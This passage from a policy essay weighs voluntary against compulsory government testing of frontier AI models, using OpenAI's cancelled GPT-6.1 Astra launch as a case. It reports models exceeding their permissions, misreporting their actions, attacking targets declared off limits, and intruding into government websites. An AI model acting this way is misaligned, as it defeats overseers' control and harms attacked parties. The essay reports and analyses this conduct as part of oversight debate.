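A voluntary system also leaves room for pressure in private. Tom's Hardware reported that the government granted customers access case by case during the GPT-5.6 preview, and nobody has published the criteria. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reports that the White House's cyber office later withheld all 30 of its records on the review framework in a freedom of information lawsuit, partly on national security grounds. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions of this importance "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Officials have a fair reason to keep the details of attacks secret, but that reason applies much less clearly to the rules for choosing customers.

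Those rules can be worth a lot of money. Ropes & Gray warns that selecting "trusted partners" could create a tiered market in which favoured companies get the most capable models early. Trevor Horwitz, security chief at the compliance firm TrustNet, told TechTarget that large developers could handle a review more easily than small ones. Small developers would also be at this disadvantage if the review were compulsory.

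Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight. On 30 November, Amodei asked for "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The same day, he announced that Anthropic had pushed back early training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called the company's delays costly and denied that a safety incident had caused this one, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

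Amodei's two announcements are consistent. A company that waits alone gives its rivals six weeks to launch first. A rule that makes every American developer wait removes most of the loss from a rival's launch, but not all of it, because Chinese developers wouldn't have to wait. Anthropic would also benefit if its competitors had to follow rules that it already largely meets, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

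On balance, the case for compulsory access is stronger, provided that the law sets published criteria and a deadline. Companies would still have reason to volunteer the extra help that testers value, since finding a flaw quickly saves them trouble later. Without such a law, officials may still get what they want through export controls, as they apparently did with GPT-5.6, and outsiders can't check whether officials treated companies equally. The weakest point in the case for compulsory access is that if an office as small as CAISI couldn't keep up with launches, reviews would lead to either long delays or approvals without proper testing.

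### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, after its own tests, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes went beyond its permissions without checking back, and in some cases did not accurately disclose its actions. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that it also did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in tests of whether it followed instructions and intended goals.

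None of these reports attributes the cancellation to a government tester's findings or a request from officials. AISI may still have had an indirect influence, because it had found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra before that model's release. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes identified an action as outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The model also sometimes kept attacking a target after testers had explicitly told it that the target was off limits. AISI published these results on the day OpenAI cancelled the newer model, but no one has shown that either event caused the other.

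OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra anyway. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published at that launch, reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. AISI's hacking tests found the opposite pattern, with Astra carrying out unsanctioned attacks far more often than Sol. Both results could be correct, since a model can behave better at office programming and worse when someone asks it to attack a network with its usual safeguards off. This is a good reason to have a second tester with different tests, but OpenAI didn't have to say which result should decide the launch.

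The cancellation is the best public evidence that a developer will give up a planned launch without being ordered to. It probably cost OpenAI fairly little, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and the company lost only the extra sales an upgrade would have brought. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the company apologised that same day for its models' intrusions into Australian government websites and was promising to resume training only with better safeguards. Releasing a model that tended to exceed its permissions would have been hard to defend that week.

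OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers got the upgrade 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended October date. If the upgrade was worth $1 million a day, a figure invented for illustration, OpenAI would have given up $17 million to $47 million. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its hacking results for the new model on 1 December, two weeks after the release, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but it had no duty to wait for them.
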